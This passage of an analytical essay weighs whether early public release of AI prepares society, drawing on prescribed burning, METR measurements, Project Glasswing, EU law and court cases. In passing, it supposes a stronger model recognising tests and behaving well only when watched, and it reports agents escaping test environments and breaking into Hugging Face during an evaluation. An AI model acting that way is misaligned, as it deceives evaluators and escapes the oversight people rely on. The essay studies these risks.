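Recent evidence supports the premise that development will continue. A developer can use its models for its own research without selling them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this at Anthropic with unusual access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

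A developer can delay the spread of an ability by withholding it, but can rarely prevent it alone, because falling costs make it likely that others will reproduce the ability. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and report that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

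Holding AI back does not necessarily lead to a sudden jump in capability. According to AI Impacts, a restriction on training causes a jump only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and progress can then catch up to roughly where it would have been. Catching up might take years if a laboratory first has to buy chips and train new models, but it takes no time if the developer has already built a stronger model and withheld it. The worry therefore applies more to withheld models than to a pause in development. Even so, a developer with three unreleased models can release them one at a time over several months. The public would face a jump only if the developer skipped the intermediate models, or if a stronger model leaked or a rival released one first.

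*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also suggests that laboratories may have less unused computing power now than they will later. If so, progress that starts now would be smoother. That is a reason to develop AI sooner, but a developer could accept it without releasing anything.

Small steps are probably easier to live with than a jump, at least for harms that people can learn to handle. Bernardi and colleagues argue that the early stages of automation would be easier to deal with than the mass discontent and political instability that a major disruption of the labour market could cause. The premise is weaker for harms that a single event could cause, because every step is another opportunity for that event.

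Most of the dispute concerns the speed of development. A successful release attracts money and competitors, which can bring the dangerous systems closer. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay about pausing AI development, objects that the overhang argument lets a second-order effect, the rebound after a slowdown, outweigh the first-order effect of gaining time. The rebound might cancel out the time gained, but the essay assumes by default that it wouldn't and places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it would.

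Whether early release leaves a society better prepared depends on how much sooner dangerous systems arrive and how much more the society learns each year by living with the earlier ones. Suppose dangerous systems would arrive in ten years if developers withheld the earlier systems, and in eight if they released them. Society would prepare through warnings, research and drills in both cases, but release would add experience with the systems themselves. For release to leave society better prepared, that experience would have to raise the preparation gained each year by more than 25%. If release cut the wait to five years, society would have to gain more than twice as much each year as it would without release.

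The 25% seems easy to reach, unlike the doubling. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because Anthropic's models would speed up its research whether or not it sold them. The calculation also leaves out the harm that released systems do in the meantime.

### The break-even condition applied to AI

Prescribed burning reduces total smoke only if T < p × (R + L), meaning that a burn's own smoke has to be less than the smoke it can be expected to prevent. A similar test for early release needs another term, U, for harm that nobody can undo:

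T + U < p × (R + L)

This AI version is an original illustration, and its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. It expresses every harm as a share of the harm a later, more dangerous system would do if people had no practice.

| | For a prescribed burn | For an AI release | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Smoke from the burn | Harm from the release while the developer can still end it | 0.05 | 0.05 |
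| U | Left out | Expected harm that continues after the developer wants to stop | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| p | Chance that a wildfire comes while the treatment works | Chance that the later danger is of a kind the exposure prepared for, and comes while the lessons still apply | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| R | Cut in wildfire smoke on treated land | Cut in harm in the area that had the practice | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| L | Wildfire prevented on other land | Harm prevented in other areas | 0.10 | 0.05 |
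| Cost, T + U | | | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Expected benefit, p × (R + L) | | | 0.35 | 0.07 |

In the favourable case, a company runs a voice-cloning system on its own servers and sells access to it. Some fraud follows, and banks stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity. The later danger is cheaper and better voice fraud, which is much the same problem. If that later fraud would have done 100 units of harm to unprepared banks, the early release causes 6 units of harm and prevents an expected 35. The expected harm prevented would still equal the harm caused if p were only 12%.

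In the unfavourable case, a company publishes the weights of a model that helps people write simple malicious software. The later danger is a system that plans and carries out whole break-ins by itself. Some habits learnt from the first model help against the second, such as installing patches promptly, but much of the experience doesn't apply. The release causes 10 units of harm and prevents 7, so it fails the test. Ordinary harm accounts for 5 of the 10 units. The other 5 are U, which assumes a 5% chance that the published weights eventually do as much harm as the later danger. Without U, the release would have passed.

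The low value of p weakens the argument even more. For a burn, p depends on whether a wildfire arrives. For early release, it depends on whether powerful AI arrives and whether the later danger resembles the earlier one. Proponents take the arrival for granted, but setting p close to 1 also assumes the resemblance. The smoke studies that treated every burn as certain to meet a wildfire made a similar mistake.

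L can also be negative, just as some fuel treatments help a fire spread. If attackers learnt enough from the voice system to do 40 units more harm in other kinds of fraud, L would be −0.40 instead of 0.10. R + L would then be zero, and the release would have no net benefit.

The harm and benefit of an early release also depend on other developers' plans. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model three months later, most of the harm, and most of the practice in dealing with it, will happen anyway. The first company should then count only the difference that its own release makes to each. "Someone else will do it" is therefore as much a reason to expect little good from a release as to expect little harm.

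### How long the preparation lasts

Prescribed burns in western conifer forests give their strongest protection for about ten years. To judge how long practice with AI stays useful, we need to know how fast the systems change. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are and doesn't mean that the system works alone for two hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

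METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the main result is that horizons double about every 3.6 months, and the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a rule that takes two years to make will therefore be nearly seven doublings behind. Officials who started work when the best systems had a one-hour horizon would finish when the best had a horizon of about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Even at the slower pace of 2019–2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, the rule would be almost four doublings behind.

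Professional AI forecasters have trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in early March that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor. The margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but the January forecast already seemed much too conservative.

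The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. Even with a 10% change, a two-year rule would still be between six and seven and a half doublings behind. The trend itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

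It is more doubtful that the trend describes real work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from those tasks with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons for real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If real ability grows more slowly, rules based on today's systems will last longer than the 3.6-month figure suggests.

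Naam's numbers are the better guide for an office manager. But an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, and a method that fails half the time is still useful to an attacker who can try again. METR's tasks include cybersecurity and are scored on that kind of checkable success, so they may describe attackers' progress better than employees'. But a time horizon doesn't measure danger, and a hundredfold longer horizon needn't mean a hundred times the harm.

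Defenders usually take longer than attackers to benefit from a new system. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" points out that putting a product online is quick, while changing habits, workflows and organisations is slow. Electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, and factories saw the gains only after their owners had redesigned them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their later essay for the institute that an attacker can skip these changes. The slow adoption that protects the economy from sudden disruption therefore also delays its defences.

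### A fire line and a download

A burn crew works inside a fire line, a strip cleared of fuel. The fire goes out when it has nothing left to burn, and even an escaped fire eventually ends. The nearest equivalent in AI to a contained burn is a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts, and withdraw the model if it proves worse than expected.

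Such a boundary can fail, because users find prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and thieves or insiders may copy its weights. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and that someone leaked it online within a week. Nobody can take back the knowledge that something is possible either, and a rival may learn what to try from that alone. So U is never quite zero, even for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

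Releasing open weights has no equivalent of a fire's control line, because anyone can copy the model and small teams can cheaply remove its safeguards. OpenAI says that a developer thinking of sharing weights should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify them. This is demanding, since the developer has to judge models that other people haven't made yet. A published model may become relatively harmless as defences improve, or more dangerous as people retrain it and connect it to better tools, and the developer can't intervene in either case.

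Some of the harm is permanent for its victims, whatever happens to the model. Bernardi and colleagues report that people have already used open models to make fake intimate images of others without consent, and images of child sexual abuse. Open weights also have advantages, including outside scrutiny and less concentration of power, which count as benefits in the condition. But once the weights are published, the developer can no longer stop the exposure, and being able to stop is much of the reason for starting with a small one.

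Withholding a model's weights delays public access for only a limited time. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are a few months at most ahead of those the public can get. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about once in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan compare relying on secrecy to relying on a dam, which does more damage when it breaks if people downstream have not prepared.

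One doubling could still be valuable if defenders use it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the strongest systems could find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them. Giving defenders early access is closer to prescribed burning than a public launch is, because selected people work on a selected area before the system is released and remove flaws that an attacker would later have used. They would have to finish the repairs before equally strong open models appear, which is more plausible for a large software company than for a rural hospital.

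### Practice on systems that behave differently

Public use is good at finding failures that people can see, including some that testing misses. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes an early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected anyone to have. It also describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

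A more capable system might fail in ways that ordinary use does not expose. A weak model may seem honest partly because it can't keep up a deception. If a stronger model could recognise a test and behave well during it, years of experience with the weak model would make people too confident in the stronger one.

A test gives evidence of safety only if safe and unsafe systems tend to get different results. Suppose an unsafe weak model passes a certain test 10% of the time and a safe one passes 95% of the time. A pass then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9.5. If an unsafe stronger model recognises the test and also passes 95% of the time, a pass is no evidence of safety. The testers would see the same result as before and might draw the same conclusion.

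The crew at Las Dispensas made a simpler version of this mistake when they relied on a test fire in light fuel. They could have seen the heavier fuel ahead, whereas an AI developer may not know which new ability has made an old test useless.

OpenAI recognises the problem and looks for safety methods that work better as models improve. It reports that AI-written critiques have helped people notice flaws, and that it has used a reasoning model's own reasoning to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. But it says using greater intelligence to align superintelligent systems is "not yet proven". These methods may well work, but each depends on the assisting model being trustworthy, which experience with a weaker model can't fully establish.

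The case for early release also contains a tension. According to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, people who fear an overhang often believe that most progress on alignment will come from studying models close to superhuman ability. If they are right, researchers can learn comparatively little about alignment from today's weaker models, and the models they could learn the most from are also the most dangerous to release. Researchers could study those models in the laboratory, which would give the public less practice but mean that developers would not have to test their most uncertain assumptions on everyone at once.

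Early release can still teach a good deal about people, such as how long a hospital takes to install a patch or whom a bank calls when its systems fail. Those lessons should carry over to a very different AI system, because the hospital and the bank will be much the same. Lessons about how the model behaves are the most likely to fail, and a developer may be unable to tell that they have failed until the new system is in use.

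## Has public release made institutions better prepared?

Living with weak AI helps only if it leaves hospitals, courts and governments better able to deal with strong AI. To show that it does, we would need a measured gain in what an institution can do, such as installing patches faster. A new law or a training budget is evidence of effort but not yet of a gain. We would also need evidence that exposure to AI caused the gain, because banks, for example, improve their defences for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. Finally, we would need evidence that the gain holds when a more capable system arrives.

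No area fully meets this standard. Software security comes closest, but its best evidence concerns a model that the developer did not release to the public.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found little evidence, across many kinds of risk, on whether resilience measures work for AI. Some of these measures, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login, make a shock less likely or less severe. Others keep essential services running during an attack, restore them afterwards, or make the next attack less damaging. Research on disasters, health and climate suggests that such measures can help, but many of those for AI are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated.

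One reason for the slow progress, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that resilience benefits everyone a little, so no single organisation has much incentive to pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems, whereas private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. One institution's progress can also depend on another's. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

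### Software security: what early access achieved

In April 2026, two months after that review came out, Anthropic began the largest test so far by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model finds software flaws and writes working attacks on them with little human help. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the makers of widely used software repair it before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not released the model publicly because no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. After a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

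The partners would have found some of the flaws without the model, so a count of flaws doesn't show what the model added. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimated the model's contribution by comparing 13 Glasswing organisations, most of them large technology firms, with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese firms from its models, so none could join. The comparison used public records of flaws disclosed from six months before the launch to six months after.

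Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month. Access raised disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The number of flaws that firms credited to their own security teams rose from about four a month to 32, which suggests that the firms were finding new flaws and not just publishing other people's reports. Mosk found no effect when applying the same method to a false launch date a year earlier.

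The estimate is smaller (about 40%) and less certain when the comparison group is 26 large firms outside China. Some of those firms may have had access too, because Anthropic admitted more than 40 organisations without naming them. Timing probably matters as well, since that comparison stops in May, before the programme expanded, and the increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. The direction of the effect is fairly well established, but its size is still uncertain.

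Mosk also found that the Glasswing firms fixed flaws about as quickly as before, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the finding covers only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed. The estimated increase was about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that the wider group reported finding in its first month. Many of the rest may not have been fixed yet.

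The most encouraging result is that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change in the comparison with large firms outside China, so most of the fall could simply reflect the larger number of flaws disclosed. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws when firms disclose 1,000, and still exploit 14 when firms disclose 2,200, the share drops from 1.4% to about 0.6% although nobody has prevented an attack. The result therefore doesn't show that attacks became rarer. It does show that publishing many more flaws had not, so far, led to more successful attacks, which was a real danger because attackers can also use disclosures to learn where to look.

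Some of the benefit may have reached firms without access. Outside researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws could not use Mythos Preview, and now had to compete with it to find flaws in the Glasswing firms' code. A researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. This is a little like leverage in prescribed burning, because treating one area also helped its neighbours.

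### Software security: the repairs that did not follow

The delay in repairs is easier to see in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software. Anthropic scanned the code, paid outside security firms to check some of the results, and publishes running totals (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
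| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in eight, leaving nearly 4,500 unpatched. Some of those reports were recent, and others were probably wrong, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. The security firms had also confirmed thousands of flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported, partly because there were too few staff to handle them. Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it as early as May to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches.

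A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 fixes against 37,966 findings and called this "a staggering failure". The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, but the dashboard reports 629 patches for the same date. The comparison with all 37,966 is also unfair to the maintainers, who had never heard of most of those findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and concluded that only part of it is valid. Outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may patch their own products without announcing it.

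VulnCheck is more convincing about the burden on volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. Even the rejected reports took time to review. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists curl's bug-reporting programme among those that closed because they couldn't keep up with their backlogs.

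A patch protects nobody until users install it. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and, as CyberScoop reports, found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a government list of those already under attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to the Center for Internet Security, the median organisation also faced about 50% more of these critical flaws. As a rough calculation, an organisation that fixed 38 out of 100 flaws in one year and 26% of 150 in the next would have fixed 39, almost the same number, while its workload grew by half. These figures predate Glasswing, but they come from the third full year of public chatbots, when early release should already have been helping.

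The US government responded quickly. On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, and two weeks or even two months for less serious ones. CISA (2026) ranks flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it would allow. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) quotes a CISA official calling the order "an initial step" against the abilities of new AI models.

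In this case, some evidence suggests that AI caused the change. ExecutiveGov reports that officials' discussions of a three-day limit for fixing flaws intensified after news about Mythos. But the public did not have that model, so officials were reacting to reports of what it could do, not to its release. We also don't know whether agencies can comply. CyberScoop reports that they were given 180 days, until about 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. Ranking flaws by exposure and ease of attack should also suit stronger AI systems, but as AI makes more attacks easy to automate, the same staff will have to fix more flaws within three days. The order doesn't bind hospitals, schools or local governments.

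### Did preparing with a weaker model help against a stronger one?

Mozilla first searched its Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, and fixed 22 security flaws in one version. Two versions later, after using an early form of Mythos Preview, it fixed 271. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* quotes Mozilla's comment that a single such flaw in well-defended software would have been "red-alert in 2025". TechRadar reports that some of the flaws were 15 to 20 years old.

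The search with the weaker model evidently left far more flaws than it removed. Anyone who took it as proof that Firefox was safe would have been badly wrong. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, and the second search may have covered more code or involved more people.

The experience may still have left Mozilla with useful working habits. Mozilla built software that ran the model through steps like those of a human security team and tested what it found, and TechRadar reports that Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in a single month. A team that already knew how to check AI findings and turn them into patches was probably quicker to use a better model, even though the weaker model's repairs were incomplete. Nobody has compared Mozilla with a similar team that started from nothing, so this is only a plausible reading.

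Businesses have also used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix security flaws. Anthropic reports that customers patched more than 2,100 in the first three weeks of a scanning product that uses the model. It attributes that speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. On this evidence, access to AI improves security most where the people who get the findings control the code and have paid staff to fix it.

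Defenders can benefit from a capable model without a public release or direct access to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes a later arrangement in which business customers receive the results of scans by a stronger model, Mythos 5, but can't use the model themselves. How long this advantage lasts depends on how soon competitors build comparable models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have them within six to twelve months.

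### European law

Software companies can begin repairing a flaw the day they learn of it, but legislators take years to respond. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The draft set duties mainly by a system's intended use, with strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and marking exams. This approach suited chatbots poorly, because a chatbot can do all of these things and its developer may not know which one a customer has in mind.

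Member states had started drafting rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, but its release made the lack of such rules hard to ignore. The final Act, in force since August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

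Those powers came 44 months after ChatGPT's launch, long enough for METR's time horizons to double about six times at the older rate or twelve times at the recent one. The rules should age better than this suggests, because a duty to assess and reduce serious risk doesn't depend on what a particular model can do, though developers may not meet it. Many large developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to tracking and reporting serious incidents, but Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge the code's effect on resilience.

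The Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from test environments, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, rules written in response to public products may not cover the strongest systems while they are still in the laboratory.

The high-risk duties are even further behind. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. More than five years after the proposal, regulators and companies still needed more time. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. A narrow rule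 against an obvious harm was much quicker to put into effect than general duties on employers and schools.

### The 2026 American midterms

The United States got an early warning about AI in elections in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission declared that a 1991 law on automated calls also covered AI-generated voices. The commission could act quickly because it only had to interpret an existing law.

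They had no equally simple answer for video. Many states passed laws on AI in political messages, but the Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write new rules. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reports that campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much on promoting these ads in the 2026 midterms as in 2024. If so, the 2024 total was only about $60,000, and that election gave officials and voters very little practice with AI advertising.

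By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. The undisclosed share of all AI-made campaign videos could be higher, because labelled videos are easy to find and researchers may miss unlabelled ones that look real.

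Missing labels don't prove that anyone was deceived. Some campaigns used AI only where they might once have bought stock footage, but one video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that never took place. A count of labels doesn't distinguish between these uses. To measure resilience, researchers would have to test whether voters had become better at recognising or doubting false videos without also rejecting true ones. The figures do show that two more years of public access had not made disclosure normal, even though the problem was well known.

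Disclosure rules also become harder to enforce as AI improves. Honest campaigns can still label their fakes, but officials have to recognise an unlabelled fake before they can punish anyone for it. Enforcement would depend less on the quality of the image if campaigns had to keep records of how they made each advertisement.

### Invented cases in court

Some lawyers have submitted court filings that cite cases invented by chatbots, complete with plausible names and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for relying on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The story was already widely known by then, and a federal judge in Texas had begun requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI for a filing or that a person had checked its output. In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued national guidance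 on lawyers' duties when they use generative AI.

Courts responded within months of the first well-known failure, and the profession as a whole within about a year, but this did not stop the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who keeps a database of court decisions on such inventions, said in the autumn of 2025 that these decisions had increased from about two a week before that spring to two or three a day. Many involved people representing themselves, whom guidance for lawyers doesn't reach, but lawyers made the same mistake. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court concluded that guidance alone was not enough and warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings.

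The rising count of invented cases is weak evidence that courts have become less prepared. More people were using AI for legal work. The database also contains only the invented cases that somebody noticed, and judges and opposing lawyers may have caught a larger share because they had learnt to look for them. Still, some lawyers failed to check their sources even after a fine made headlines around the world.

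Looking up every cited case will expose invented ones however convincing the chatbot becomes, because the check relies on official records and not on the reader's ability to spot a fake. But a lawyer can catch a misrepresented real case only by reading the decision. Better models should invent fewer cases, so misrepresentations may make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

### The case for resilience

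Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislators, several agencies and many local organisations to act together. By contrast, the president can restrict an AI company with a single order, and the company bears most of the cost. Resilience may therefore look ineffective because few governments have seriously tried it.

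Restrictions can also keep useful tools from defenders. The US government once limited exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. It later lifted most of the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Glasswing supports this part of the argument, since firms with access to the strongest model found many more of their own flaws than firms without it. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient and want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids.

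For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Both measures would hinder an attacker using any AI system. This is good advice, and it should hold up better as AI systems improve than teaching people to spot the mistakes of current ones. But neither measure requires releasing a model first.

### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of early release, we would have to compare the world with a similar one in which developers had kept their chatbots private. ChatGPT became available in most countries at about the same time, and no large democracy went several years without such tools. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, but that was too short a time for its courts or schools to develop differently from those in France.

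Comparing the years before and after release can't separate the effects of release from everything else that changed. Suppose lawyers in a hypothetical court system prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, and 100 of them cite cases that don't exist. Two years later they prepare 100,000, and 700 cite nonexistent cases. The number of bad filings has risen sevenfold, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.7%. Lawyers may have become more careful, or the chatbots may make fewer mistakes.

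The figures also don't show what would have happened if developers had waited and released only a more reliable chatbot. The court might have avoided most of those 800 bad filings. Or, without the lesson of *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers might have trusted the better system completely and not checked for its rarer errors.

Even the Glasswing study fills only part of this gap. The Chinese firms had AI tools of their own, so Mosk measured the benefit of using one especially strong model instead of weaker ones, rather than the benefit of having any AI at all. The Glasswing firms had also been using public models for years, which may have helped them use Mythos Preview well. If so, earlier public release contributed to their results, but the study can't show how much.

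Critics who blame early release for fake videos or invented cases also cannot know what would have happened without it. A rival's model or a leaked one might have caused similar trouble a year later. Fire researchers cannot observe the wildfire that a particular burn prevented either, but they can compare thousands of treated and untreated places.

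## Do small AI failures lead to correction or to complacency?

The case for early release assumes that people who suffer a small failure will fix its cause. In commercial aviation they often do. But a small failure can also make people less careful. NASA engineers saw damage to the space shuttle on one flight after another, and each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable, until it killed a crew.

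The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, is the AI incident that best tests the assumption. OpenAI has since changed how it trains and tests its models. But the agents were in an internal evaluation, so the incident does little to support the idea that the public has to use AI before anyone can learn from its failures.

### How aviation learns from narrow escapes

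In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the pilots at TWA.

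Sixteen months after the crash, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national system where pilots, controllers and mechanics can confidentially report mistakes and narrow escapes. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish airlines or pilots, and it removes names before sharing reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, which gives them a reason to report events that nobody else noticed.

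A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It doesn't need the airline's permission, and because it can't write rules, it has none of its own to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, credit aviation's exhaustive investigations with keeping fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. Better engines, instruments and training also deserve credit, but many of those improvements came from studying accidents.

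Pilots' reports still leave out a lot. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) records a workshop at which the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf explained why many types of near miss can go unreported. A rise in reports could therefore mean either that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report.

In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) suspects that every disaster inquiry has recommended ways to prevent another disaster, yet similar disasters recur. Cooke's explanation is that some organisations have no system for learning from smaller incidents, and so no memory of them. The Dulles crash shows that it isn't enough for one company to remember an incident. If an AI developer learns from a near miss but keeps it private, its competitors can make the same mistake.

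### When disasters change policy

Disasters can also change the law. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls some of them focusing events, meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at roughly the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997) and *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland argues that such events can make it possible to pass policies that had been stalled for years. Attention alone is rarely enough. Usually somebody also has a proposal ready and an organised group to press for it.

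For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, using ideas from that debate. Birkland also found that earthquakes led to more sustained policy work than hurricanes, partly because a community of seismologists and engineers kept pressing for it.

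People reach for the proposals they already have, so they can also adopt a bad one. The fires of 1910 were a focusing event for American forestry, and the people who had a plan ready wanted to put out every fire. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more recent example: after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do.

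A disaster may also change very little. Before COVID, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether a leak caused the pandemic, but argue that even a small chance of one should have ended the riskiest work. In August 2025 that research continued largely without restriction around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that reform may even have become harder, because the subject is now more politicised.

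### Why a lucky escape reassures people

After a near miss, unlike a disaster, people can disagree about whether anything went wrong. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. According to the summary in *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought the manager more deserving of promotion after a near miss than when the same decisions ended in failure.

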